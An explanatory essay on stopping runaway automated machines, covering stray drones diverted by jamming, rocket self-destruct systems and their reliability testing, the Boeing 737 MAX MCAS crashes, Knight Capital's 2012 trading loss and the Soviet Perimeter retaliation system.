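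Their reasoning was sound, even though somebody died. They were comparing a likely crash in thinly populated country with wreckage that was certain to fall over an area they could not choose precisely. The better chance to limit the harm came earlier, before the jet left Soviet-controlled airspace. The Soviet defence minister promised to find out why Warsaw Pact forces had failed to detect it and shoot it down, according to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The Belgian government protested that Moscow had given no warning.

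It can be safer to stop a runaway aircraft later, whereas stopping Wiener's bottle factory sooner was always better. A machine's "damage potential", as Scharre calls it, depends partly on how hazardous its surroundings are, and an aircraft's surroundings change as it flies. It may fly for an hour without harming anyone and then do all of its damage when it crashes, so where it comes down matters more than how long it flies.

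### Jamming and the stray drones of 2025 and 2026

Faults and accidents broke the links in these cases, but an enemy can also disrupt them on purpose. Long-range attack drones often fly a programmed route by satellite navigation, so there may be no pilot's signal to block. An enemy can instead jam the faint navigation signals or send false ones (known as spoofing) that make the drone miscalculate its position. The drone, still carrying its warhead, then continues its mission off course.

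Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports and energy sites have sent many drones close to the Baltic states and Finland. In August 2025, one left a crater in Estonia's Tartu County. TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025) reports that the head of Estonia's security service thought Russian jamming had diverted it from a target inside Russia. In TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia*, an Estonian intelligence officer said that Russia uses jamming to protect important sites and is not aiming it at Estonia in particular.

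More drones strayed in 2026. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) describes one that crashed in Lithuania on 23 March during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, one came down in Latvia and another hit a power plant chimney in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply. Two more crashed in Finland on 29 March. Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

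In May, a drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne, The Kyiv Independent reports. Latvia's prime minister dismissed the defence minister in a row over stray drones, lost a coalition partner and had to resign, according to DW.

Jamming is the most likely explanation for most of these flights, though officials often offered it as a first estimate, and an ordinary fault can also make a drone lose its way. Both sides' defences send drones off course. Ukrainian defences had earlier pushed Russian drones into the Baltic states (LRT, 2026).

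Countries that these drones fly over cannot send them commands, so they can only wait or try to shoot them down. A NATO fighter shot one down over eastern Latvia in August 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* (2026). Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) describes a drone that entered Lithuania from Belarus one night in November. NATO jets found it near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over a built-up area. They later tried twice to shoot it down and failed, and it flew on into Latvia. Searchers found the remains of a missile on the ground. Another drone crossed briefly into Latvia on 27 November. The Latvian military launched an interceptor drone, which returned without confirmation that the intruder had been destroyed, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*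 (2026).

Programming a drone to disarm itself outside a permitted area is little use when jamming has corrupted its coordinates. Programming it to ditch whenever its navigation signal fails would protect neighbouring countries, but it would also let Russia defeat every attack by jamming that signal. Armies therefore have a strong reason not to build weapons that disable themselves when they lose a signal.

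### Why rockets carry explosives to destroy themselves

A launch range can use a harsher default because no enemy is trying to exploit its safety rules. It also has fewer options, since a rocket can't circle while engineers repair a radio. If the rocket turns towards a town with its tanks nearly full, people may have only seconds to act.

Most large American rockets therefore carry a flight termination system. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket by radar and by its own transmissions, and watches a continuously updated estimate of where it would land if its engines stopped immediately. If that point crosses a limit drawn to protect people, the officer sends a coded radio command. Receivers on the rocket decode the command and set off explosive charges that split the propellant tanks. Some systems only shut down the engines, which is enough if the rocket will then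 fall into empty sea.

Losing track of the rocket can also lead to its destruction. Before launch, analysts work out how long the rocket could fly unobserved before it could endanger people. If the officer has no good tracking data by the end of that time, the rule is to end the flight. This may destroy a healthy rocket, but it makes the system fail-safe for the people under its path.

### How to show that a destruct system will work

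The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires a flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence where a stray rocket could do serious harm. This means the system should work at least 999 times in 1,000. The 95% confidence level sets how strong the evidence for that reliability must be, and it makes the requirement much harder to meet than the reliability figure alone suggests.

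Suppose that engineers test the system n times and it never fails. If its true reliability were only 0.999, the chance of such a perfect run would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. To reach 95% confidence, the engineers need enough tests to make that chance no more than 5%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 tests without a failure, or about 4,740 if one test fails. Even a good system may fall short of this standard. One that is exactly 99.9% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. A system ten times better, which fails once in 10,000 uses, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of them.

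Engineers test the parts of a rocket's self-destruct system separately, under harsher heat and vibration than they expect in flight, because showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence by testing whole rockets would mean destroying 2,995 of them without a failure. They also install two separate chains of receivers, batteries and detonators, either of which can destroy the rocket. If each chain works 97% of the time and the two fail independently, both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, which gives a reliability of 0.9991. Showing 97% reliability for one chain with the same confidence takes only 99 tests without a failure.

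The saving depends on assuming that the two chains fail independently. If a shared fault, such as a bad batch of detonators, disabled both chains once in 500 launches, the system could never be more than 99.8% reliable, however well each chain did in its own tests. The tests also have to measure the right thing, as SpaceX found in 2023.

### Failing to stop and stopping by mistake

SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas for the first time on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble. The automatic termination system issued the destruct command and, according to SpaceX, all the detonators fired as expected. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, estimated that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after that.

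Nearly all of the delay in stopping the rocket came after the destruct command. The charges went off but did not promptly destroy the tanks. Even a long series of perfect detonator tests would not have revealed this problem. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

The opposite error had ended the first flight of Electron, a small rocket that the company Rocket Lab launched from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. About four minutes after lift-off, with the rocket already in space, safety officials lost its position data and terminated the flight. Electron was on course, and Rocket Lab's own receivers were getting good data the whole time. The safety officials' data was corrupted because a contractor had set up some of the ground receivers without turning on error correction, which repairs damaged data.

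The officials were nevertheless right to follow the rule, given what they could see. With invented figures, suppose that destroying a healthy rocket costs $10 million and that letting a stray one hit a town costs $10 billion. If p is the chance that the rocket is really heading for the town, termination is worthwhile when:

p × $10 billion > (1 − p) × $10 million

This holds for any p above about 0.1%. At that threshold, officials would destroy 999 healthy rockets for each dangerous one, and the losses would equal the harm prevented. To avoid ever destroying a healthy rocket, officials would have to wait until they were nearly certain that a rocket was dangerous, and by then it might have reached the town.

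Destroying a runaway vehicle is harder to justify when the attempt itself does damage, as it did at Palmdale, and much harder when passengers are on board. Airliners carry no destruct charges, and pilots need a different way to switch off automation that counteracts their control inputs, as it did on Boeing's 737 MAX.

Making a stop easy to trigger also makes accidental activation more likely. On the frigate USS Halyburton, an operator's headset cord touched the space bar of a Fire Scout control station and started the helicopter's self-destruct countdown. The space bar had unexpectedly begun to act as the enter key, according to a Pentagon test report quoted by UAS Vision. Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self destructs unmanned Navy copter* reports that the self-destruct procedure takes several steps to complete and that the Fire Scout survived. Extra steps help prevent accidental destruction,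 but they also slow an operator who needs to destroy the aircraft in an emergency.

### Why computers are replacing the range officer

On newer rockets, onboard computers decide whether to terminate the flight. They work out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compare it with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and fire the charges if the rocket crosses one. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with such a system since 2017, and Rocket Lab adopted one for Electron in 2019.

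One reason for the change is that a computer can act in a fraction of a second, while an officer has to look at a display, judge whether it is right and press a button. The change also saves money, because the range needs fewer tracking radars, powerful command transmitters and staff standing by for each launch. It also makes it easier to fly from remote places, or to follow several pieces at once when boosters return to land while the upper stage continues to orbit.

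The change also means that the decision to destroy a rocket no longer depends on a radio link to the ground, so a misconfigured ground receiver can't lead to the destruction of a healthy rocket, and a broken transmitter can't prevent the destruction of a stray one. Starship already had an automatic system in April 2023, but deciding faster didn't help because the explosive charges were too weak. Because no officer reviews the decision in flight, the limits must be set correctly before launch.

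In March 2024, a Japanese rocket called Kairos destroyed itself about five seconds after its first lift-off. Its builder, Space One, found that the first stage produced slightly less thrust than engineers had predicted. The motor was working, but the rocket was flying more slowly than the computer's limits allowed.

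## Boeing's 737 MAX and Knight Capital: faults that operators could not switch off in time

A pilot or a trader is better placed to stop a machine than a range officer watching a rocket, because the command channel works and the means of switching the machine off is within reach. The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had these advantages in 2018 and 2019, as did the staff of the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. None of them found the right switch, or the right way to use it, in time to prevent serious damage.

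### How MCAS pushed the nose down

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down.

Pilots normally raise and lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column. This moves the elevators, hinged panels on the back edge of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. They can also tilt the whole stabiliser, which they call trimming. Trimming has a stronger effect, and it lasts after the pilot lets go. MCAS worked by trimming, in these steps:

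1. A vane on the side of the nose turned with the airflow and measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.
2. If the reading was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the flight computer tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds, or about 2.5 degrees in all.
3. The pilot could interrupt this and reverse it with an electric trim switch on the control wheel.
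4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

When the vane is working, pushing the nose down brings its reading back to normal and MCAS stops. A broken vane can keep giving the same high reading whatever the aircraft does, and the original MCAS had no limit on how many times it could act.

Boeing meant MCAS to work unnoticed and left it out of the MAX's manuals and training, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and would handle it in seconds. Pilots normally stop a runaway stabiliser by using a pair of cutout switches between their seats to disconnect the electric motor that moves it.

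### Lion Air 610

In October 2018 the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor to one of its MAX jets. A supplier had calibrated the sensor wrongly during an earlier repair and had not caught the mistake. According to the findings that Aviation Safety Network reprints, investigators could not establish whether Lion Air's mechanics tested it properly during installation. A cockpit alert should have warned that the two sensors disagreed, but it did not appear.

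The sensor caused trouble on the next flight. The Independent reports that a third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, helped the crew solve the problem. Although they had never heard of MCAS, they stopped it with the cutout switches, which are part of the runaway stabiliser checklist, and landed in Jakarta.

However, according to the list of contributing factors on the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives website, they recorded neither the checklist nor the stick shaker in the aircraft's log. The stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, had gone on continuously. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore did not know what to repair, and the next crew did not know what had worked.

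That crew took off the next morning, 29 October, as flight 610. MCAS began pushing the nose down soon after take-off, and the captain kept countering it for a while. To look for the cause, he handed control to the first officer, who could not control the aircraft. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The jet hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau.

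KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) traced the loss of control to a faulty sensor, the only source of data for a system that nobody had told the pilots about. Euronews (2019) reports that nobody had told them how to respond quickly when it went wrong either. The report also criticised the crew's flying, use of checklists and division of work, weaknesses that had already shown up in training. But the captain was trying to diagnose, between alarms and radio calls, a fault that three other pilots had dealt with the day before, and a paragraph about it in the log might have spared him the need to do so.

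### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive explaining how MCAS could fail, and Boeing told airlines about the system by name. Ethiopian Airlines revised its MAX manuals the day the directive came out. Its pilots therefore had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked, though perhaps not all of them had absorbed it. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, points out that the airline sent the material only through an electronic document system, with no way to check that crews had read and understood it.

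Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. Just after lift-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane showed no more than 15.3. The BEA thinks a bird probably broke the left vane. The captain's stick shaker started and continued almost until the end of the flight, and the false angle also corrupted the airspeed and altitude on his display.

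The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected itself after 32 seconds. Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting, which met the last condition for MCAS to activate.

The table below starts from that moment. It gives the stabiliser's position on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree, 4 is neutral and a lower number means the nose is pushed down. The position after the second activation comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020).

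| Minutes and seconds | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 0:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again | 2.3 to 0.4 |
| 0:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 0:38 | Crew moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | MCAS commands nose-down, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 1:49 | First officer tries the hand wheel | 2.3 |
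| 3:11 | Switches back on, two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS activates for 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | Recording ends | |

The first officer, who was 25 and had 361 flying hours, twice suggested using the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. The captain agreed at once. The switches worked, and the next MCAS command five seconds later did not move the stabiliser.

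### Why the cutout switches did not give back control

The cutout switches stopped MCAS by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor, but the pilots' electric trim used the same motor. By using the switches, the crew also lost their best tool for moving the stabiliser back. The stabiliser was now stuck about 2.5 units too far nose-down for the aircraft's speed.

Pilots can also move the stabiliser by turning a hand wheel next to each of them. Each unit of movement takes about 15 turns, so the crew needed about 40. The first officer tried for several seconds and told the captain that it was not working. Boeing calculated that turning the wheel required a force of 42 to 53 pounds (19 to 24 kilograms), Aviation Week reports.

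The wheel was stiff partly because the pilots were pulling on the control column. Pulling raises the elevators, and the air pressing on them loads the whole stabiliser, which makes the wheel harder to turn. Flying faster increases the load, and the engines were still near take-off power. If the pilots had stopped pulling, the wheel would have become easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped.

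Investigators tried to turn the trim wheel by hand in a training simulator in Addis Ababa. With the stabiliser at 2.5 units, two pilots together could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not move it at all at 250 or 300 knots. A more accurate test rig in Seattle could reproduce only 1.5 units of the stabiliser error. At 340 knots, participants could not turn the rig's wheel with one hand and found it awkward to turn with two.

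For two and a half minutes after the cutout, the crew held the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The aircraft mostly climbed during this time, so the cutout had delayed the danger, but only for as long as the crew had the strength to keep pulling. The captain said that pulling was not enough, and they turned the switches back on. They then used the electric trim only twice, very briefly. Five seconds after the second use, MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time. When the recording ended, 23 seconds later, the aircraft was diving at more than 40 degrees and about 500 knots (930 kilometres an hour). All 157 people on board died, which brought the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

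### Whether the crew could have recovered

The final Ethiopian report attributes the crash to MCAS alone. The BEA, which took part in the investigation, asked the Ethiopian bureau to attach its objections to the report. The American investigators also published their own comments. According to Flightradar24, these steps were highly unusual for both agencies.

The BEA's strongest criticism concerns the electric trim. The captain's nine-second input raised the stabiliser by 1.9 units, or about 0.21 units a second. At that rate, holding the switch for roughly another 12 seconds would have removed the remaining 2.5 units. MCAS could not have interfered, because it activates only after the pilot releases the switch. The crew could then have used the cutout switches and hardly needed to pull on the column. According to the BEA, crews who flew the simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming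 until the column felt light, although they recognised that pilots seldom need so much trim in normal flight. The captain of flight 302 released the switch at about the time the ground-proximity alarm stopped.

The BEA also faults the crew for not reducing thrust. Lower speed would have eased the load but would not have been enough by itself, because a slower aircraft needs more nose-up trim to fly level. In the Ethiopian simulator, correcting the stabiliser took 42 turns of the wheel at 300 knots and about 65 at 220. A pilot who adjusted the thrust by hand and tried to return to the airport without moving the stabiliser also failed.

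So the crew chose the right switch but used it about 12 seconds too early. Trimming first and then cutting out makes sense to somebody who understands that MCAS is moving the stabiliser, that it will start again, and that the cutout also disables the electric trim. The crew had 38 seconds to work this out while the captain's column shook to warn that the aircraft was flying too slowly. Less than a minute later, another alarm sounded because the aircraft was flying too fast.

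The BEA is right that the crew missed chances to steady the aircraft before MCAS first activated, but that hardly excuses the design. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the failure in seconds, and on flight 302 even a prompt and broadly correct response was not enough.

### What Boeing changed

Authorities grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS: it activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and a pilot can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and the training, which now covers the manual trim wheel.

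The first change would have kept MCAS off on flight 302, because the two vanes disagreed by about 59 degrees. Comparing two sensors can't establish which one is right, but the computer only has to detect that they differ and keep MCAS off. This makes the design fail-safe, although MCAS is lost whenever one vane breaks. If both vanes failed in the same way, the other two changes would still limit MCAS to a single push that the pilot could resist.

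Boeing could have kept MCAS as it was and trained pilots to respond faster. Instead it removed most of the need for a response.

### How Knight Capital revived its retired code

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its systems, an order router called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. The account of what went wrong comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the stock market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

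The trouble started with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. The change did no harm for seven years because nobody started Power Peg, but the function could still run and would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

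In 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would now send an order through the new code. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. The eighth server would still run Power Peg when it received an order flagged "yes".

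From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on these warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them.

### What happened in 45 minutes

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth rapidly sent child orders and kept sending them after it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass that information to SMARS.

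In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. That comes to nearly 1,500 trades a second, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions:

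$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

Knight's losses averaged about $170,000 a second, but they did not build up evenly, and the firm did not know the full amount until it had got rid of the shares.

At the market opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, but that account collected leftover trades from several systems, so they could not quickly find the source. Knight's main monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for an incident like this, and its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market.

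In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Only that code kept Power Peg from starting, so incoming orders then activated it on those seven servers too. Undoing the latest change is usually a sound first step when a system misbehaves just after an update, but here the fault was on the one server that did not have the new code.

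The harm also spread beyond Knight. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

### Testing or an automatic cut-off

Since 2011, regulators' market access rule had required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, whether its financial limits automatically blocked orders, and how it responded to incidents. Knight then had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concluded that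 other firms need controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

One objection is that Knight needed better testing, not an off switch, and the SEC's findings support it. A second technician could have noticed the server that had been missed and prevented the episode. A retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter, and someone who read the e-mails might have found the fault before the market opened. These checks would have taken little effort, whereas an off switch can only limit a loss that has already begun.

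Tests only help if somebody thinks of the right ones. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster drill to quote prices. It fixed that problem but did not check whether its systems could send other kinds of wrong orders. The SEC criticised this habit of guarding only against an exact repeat.

An automatic cut-off can work even when no one knows the cause of a fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, and at that rate a working cut-off would have triggered in less than a second. An even simpler control would have compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it.

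A cut-off can also stop a healthy system, as happened when safety officials ended an Electron rocket's flight. The account held ordinary positions from other sources, so a strict limit might have halted Knight's router, SMARS, on a busy but normal morning and left customers' orders waiting. A firm would have to set the limit high enough to make this rare. Even a limit of $200 million, a hundred times higher, would have stopped SMARS in under a minute and a half. Knight could have built such a cut-off, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies that lost too much money.

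Testing is the cheaper protection against the faults that people foresee, and a cut-off limits the cost of the others. Knight needed both.

### When diagnosis takes longer than the harm

MCAS and Power Peg did what they were programmed to do. MCAS lowered the nose because its only sensor showed too steep an angle, and Power Peg kept trading because it received no signal that its orders had been filled. This made both hard to diagnose. A machine that breaks down often stops or fails in an obvious way, but these two kept carrying out well-formed actions for a reason that was invisible from the outside.

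The time people take to decide to stop a machine includes the time they spend diagnosing the fault. Knight's staff noticed the problem at the opening bell and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for its cause. They didn't need to know the cause to disconnect SMARS from the market, but nobody had told them when they should. If someone had disconnected it after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million, a ninth of the actual loss.

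Disconnecting first and investigating later works when the stopped state is reasonably safe. A broker that stops sending orders annoys its customers and still has to sell the shares it bought by mistake, but it stops buying more. The Ethiopian crew disconnected first, and quickly, but were left with an aircraft they could hold level only by applying force to the controls. Somebody has to work out beforehand what condition the switch will leave the aircraft in, and Boeing did this properly only after the second crash.

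## The Soviet Perimeter system and the idea of a doomsday machine

Nuclear planners have sometimes wanted a retaliation that an enemy can't prevent by killing the people who would order it. In a fail-deadly weapon system, loss of contact with commanders is one of the conditions for firing, whereas a drone that loses contact may circle or fly home. The Soviet Union built a fail-deadly system in the 1980s, called Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand. People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces disagree about whether it could ever fire without a human decision.

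### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, imagined the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an extract reprinted by Air Force Magazine, describes a device deep underground that costs perhaps $10 billion and whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

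According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, "non-accident prone" and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four. It threatens everybody, no attacker can escape the punishment, an enemy who knows about it has every reason to believe the threat, and $10 billion is not much for a weapon that makes all others unnecessary. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, it would seem ideal for deterring a direct attack.

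Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. But the automatic response also makes the threat so convincing. Kahn didn't think removing the computer would solve this. A doomsday machine that leaders set off by hand would still give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world, and he doubted that any Western government would pay billions for that.

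He also imagined a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviets committed any act on a published list. The Soviets would then rush to build their own. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from having such a machine, so the two could not safely coexist.

Kahn meant these devices as caricatures. According to the magazine's introduction, he was attacking the prevailing view at the time that a nuclear war would be instant, automatic and unstoppable. He had worried that some colonel would issue a formal requirement for a doomsday machine, and was surprised that everybody hated the idea.

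Perimeter is closer to another device Kahn imagined, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically lead each side to destroy the other if deterrence failed. It would not be designed to kill the rest of humanity. Kahn thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### How Perimeter works

From the early 1970s, the main Soviet plan for a nuclear war was to absorb the American attack and then fire whatever missiles had survived. This required somebody alive to give the order and a working communications link to transmit it. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could eliminate both within minutes, as David Hoffman recounts in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book *The Dead Hand*.

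Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, brought Perimeter to public attention in a New York Times article. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) relied on Russians who had designed and operated the system and on American officials who confirmed important details. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his account unlikely but by no means impossible. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, later described the procedures in a book. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws on that book.

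Put together, these accounts give the following sequence:

1. The early-warning system reports an attack. The political and military leaders hold a conference call and can issue a "preliminary command". Until they do, the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. Instruments check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. A reserve command post checks whether it can still reach the leaders and the General Staff, the head of the armed forces. If it can, the decision stays with them.
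4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, the reserve post can issue the launch order itself. Hoffman puts three duty officers there, in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground.
5. Command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
6. Missiles that have survived in their silos launch without any action by their crews.

The conditions for a launch order can be written in one line:

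preliminary command + explosions + no contact + officers' decision → launch order

All four have to hold. A fully automatic version would drop the officers' decision and keep the other three.

The preliminary command changes how the system responds to a loss of contact. In peacetime, cutting every cable to the General Staff would leave the reserve post unable to launch anything, so the system is fail-safe against a broken link. After the preliminary command, the same broken link meets one of the conditions for a nuclear strike, and the leaders prevent a launch by staying alive and in contact.

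Blair's best evidence was an exercise on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent what he calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which took off and relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew to a test area in Kamchatka, in the far east of the country. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which came 40 minutes apart and at first seemed unremarkable.

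Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the communication system that uses command rockets. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) uses "Dead Hand" for the whole approach, which also includes underground and airborne command posts and several other ways to deliver an order.

### Whether anyone built a fully automatic version

The 1984 exercise shows that the rockets could relay a launch order and that a missile would launch on receiving it, but not whether the order could be given without people. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automated. If the team's work was mechanical, its presence was not much of a safeguard.

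The people who should know contradict each other. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the American analyst John Hines in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger. It used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. His institute director and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeyev, evidently by then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon.

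General Andrian Danilevich, another interviewee in that study, agreed that the Soviets had looked into automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several others said that the automatic trigger did go into service, for use only in a crisis, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Some Western writers agree with them, but Hoffman sides with Surikov and writes that the Soviets reconsidered the automatic plan and built a semi-automatic system instead.

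A Soviet document from 1985 is stronger evidence than anyone's memory. Its author complained that the leadership was paying too little attention to a proposal for a fully automatic retaliation system, which would be an odd complaint if such a system was already on duty. The date also fits Surikov's story, since Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Podvig concludes from the documents that the Soviet system never operated in automatic mode, but adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at a reserve post would have had.

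Part of the disagreement may come from confusing what the equipment could do with how the Soviets used it, since a system can have an automatic mode that nobody has ever selected. The dispute came up again in September 2026, when Russian journalists quoted Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general who had worked on upgrading a reserve command post. Khalin had written that the post could now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Podvig replies that this capability is not entirely new, because it also existed in the 1980s.

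Podvig also doubts that the setting matters much. If an officer's instructions are to turn a key when a red light comes on, wiring the light directly to the lock changes little. But Soviet officers did not always follow their instructions. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. It helped that nothing else that day suggested a war. Officers in a sealed bunker, with signs of explosions on their instruments and no answer from Moscow, would have had much less reason to doubt a launch instruction.

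### The system today

Perimeter is still in use in some form. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* described a large upgrade of Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The Danish outlet had collected more than two million Russian procurement documents. They showed that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought this one site more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

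The documents are good evidence of construction, but they give little support for the word "reactivated". Podvig points to a poster, found by Russian journalists, that gives the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. Construction began in 1982, after surveyors confirmed that radio signals pass unusually well through the rock, and nothing on the poster suggests that the unit ever stopped operating. Podvig thinks the upgrade probably gave the bunker more capabilities, but he sees no evidence that its function changed.

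A bunker can be ready even if no one has issued the preliminary command. Nicholas Thompson, then an editor at Wired magazine, had interviewed many people who knew about Perimeter. He said in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009) that, as far as he understood, the system still existed but was not switched on.

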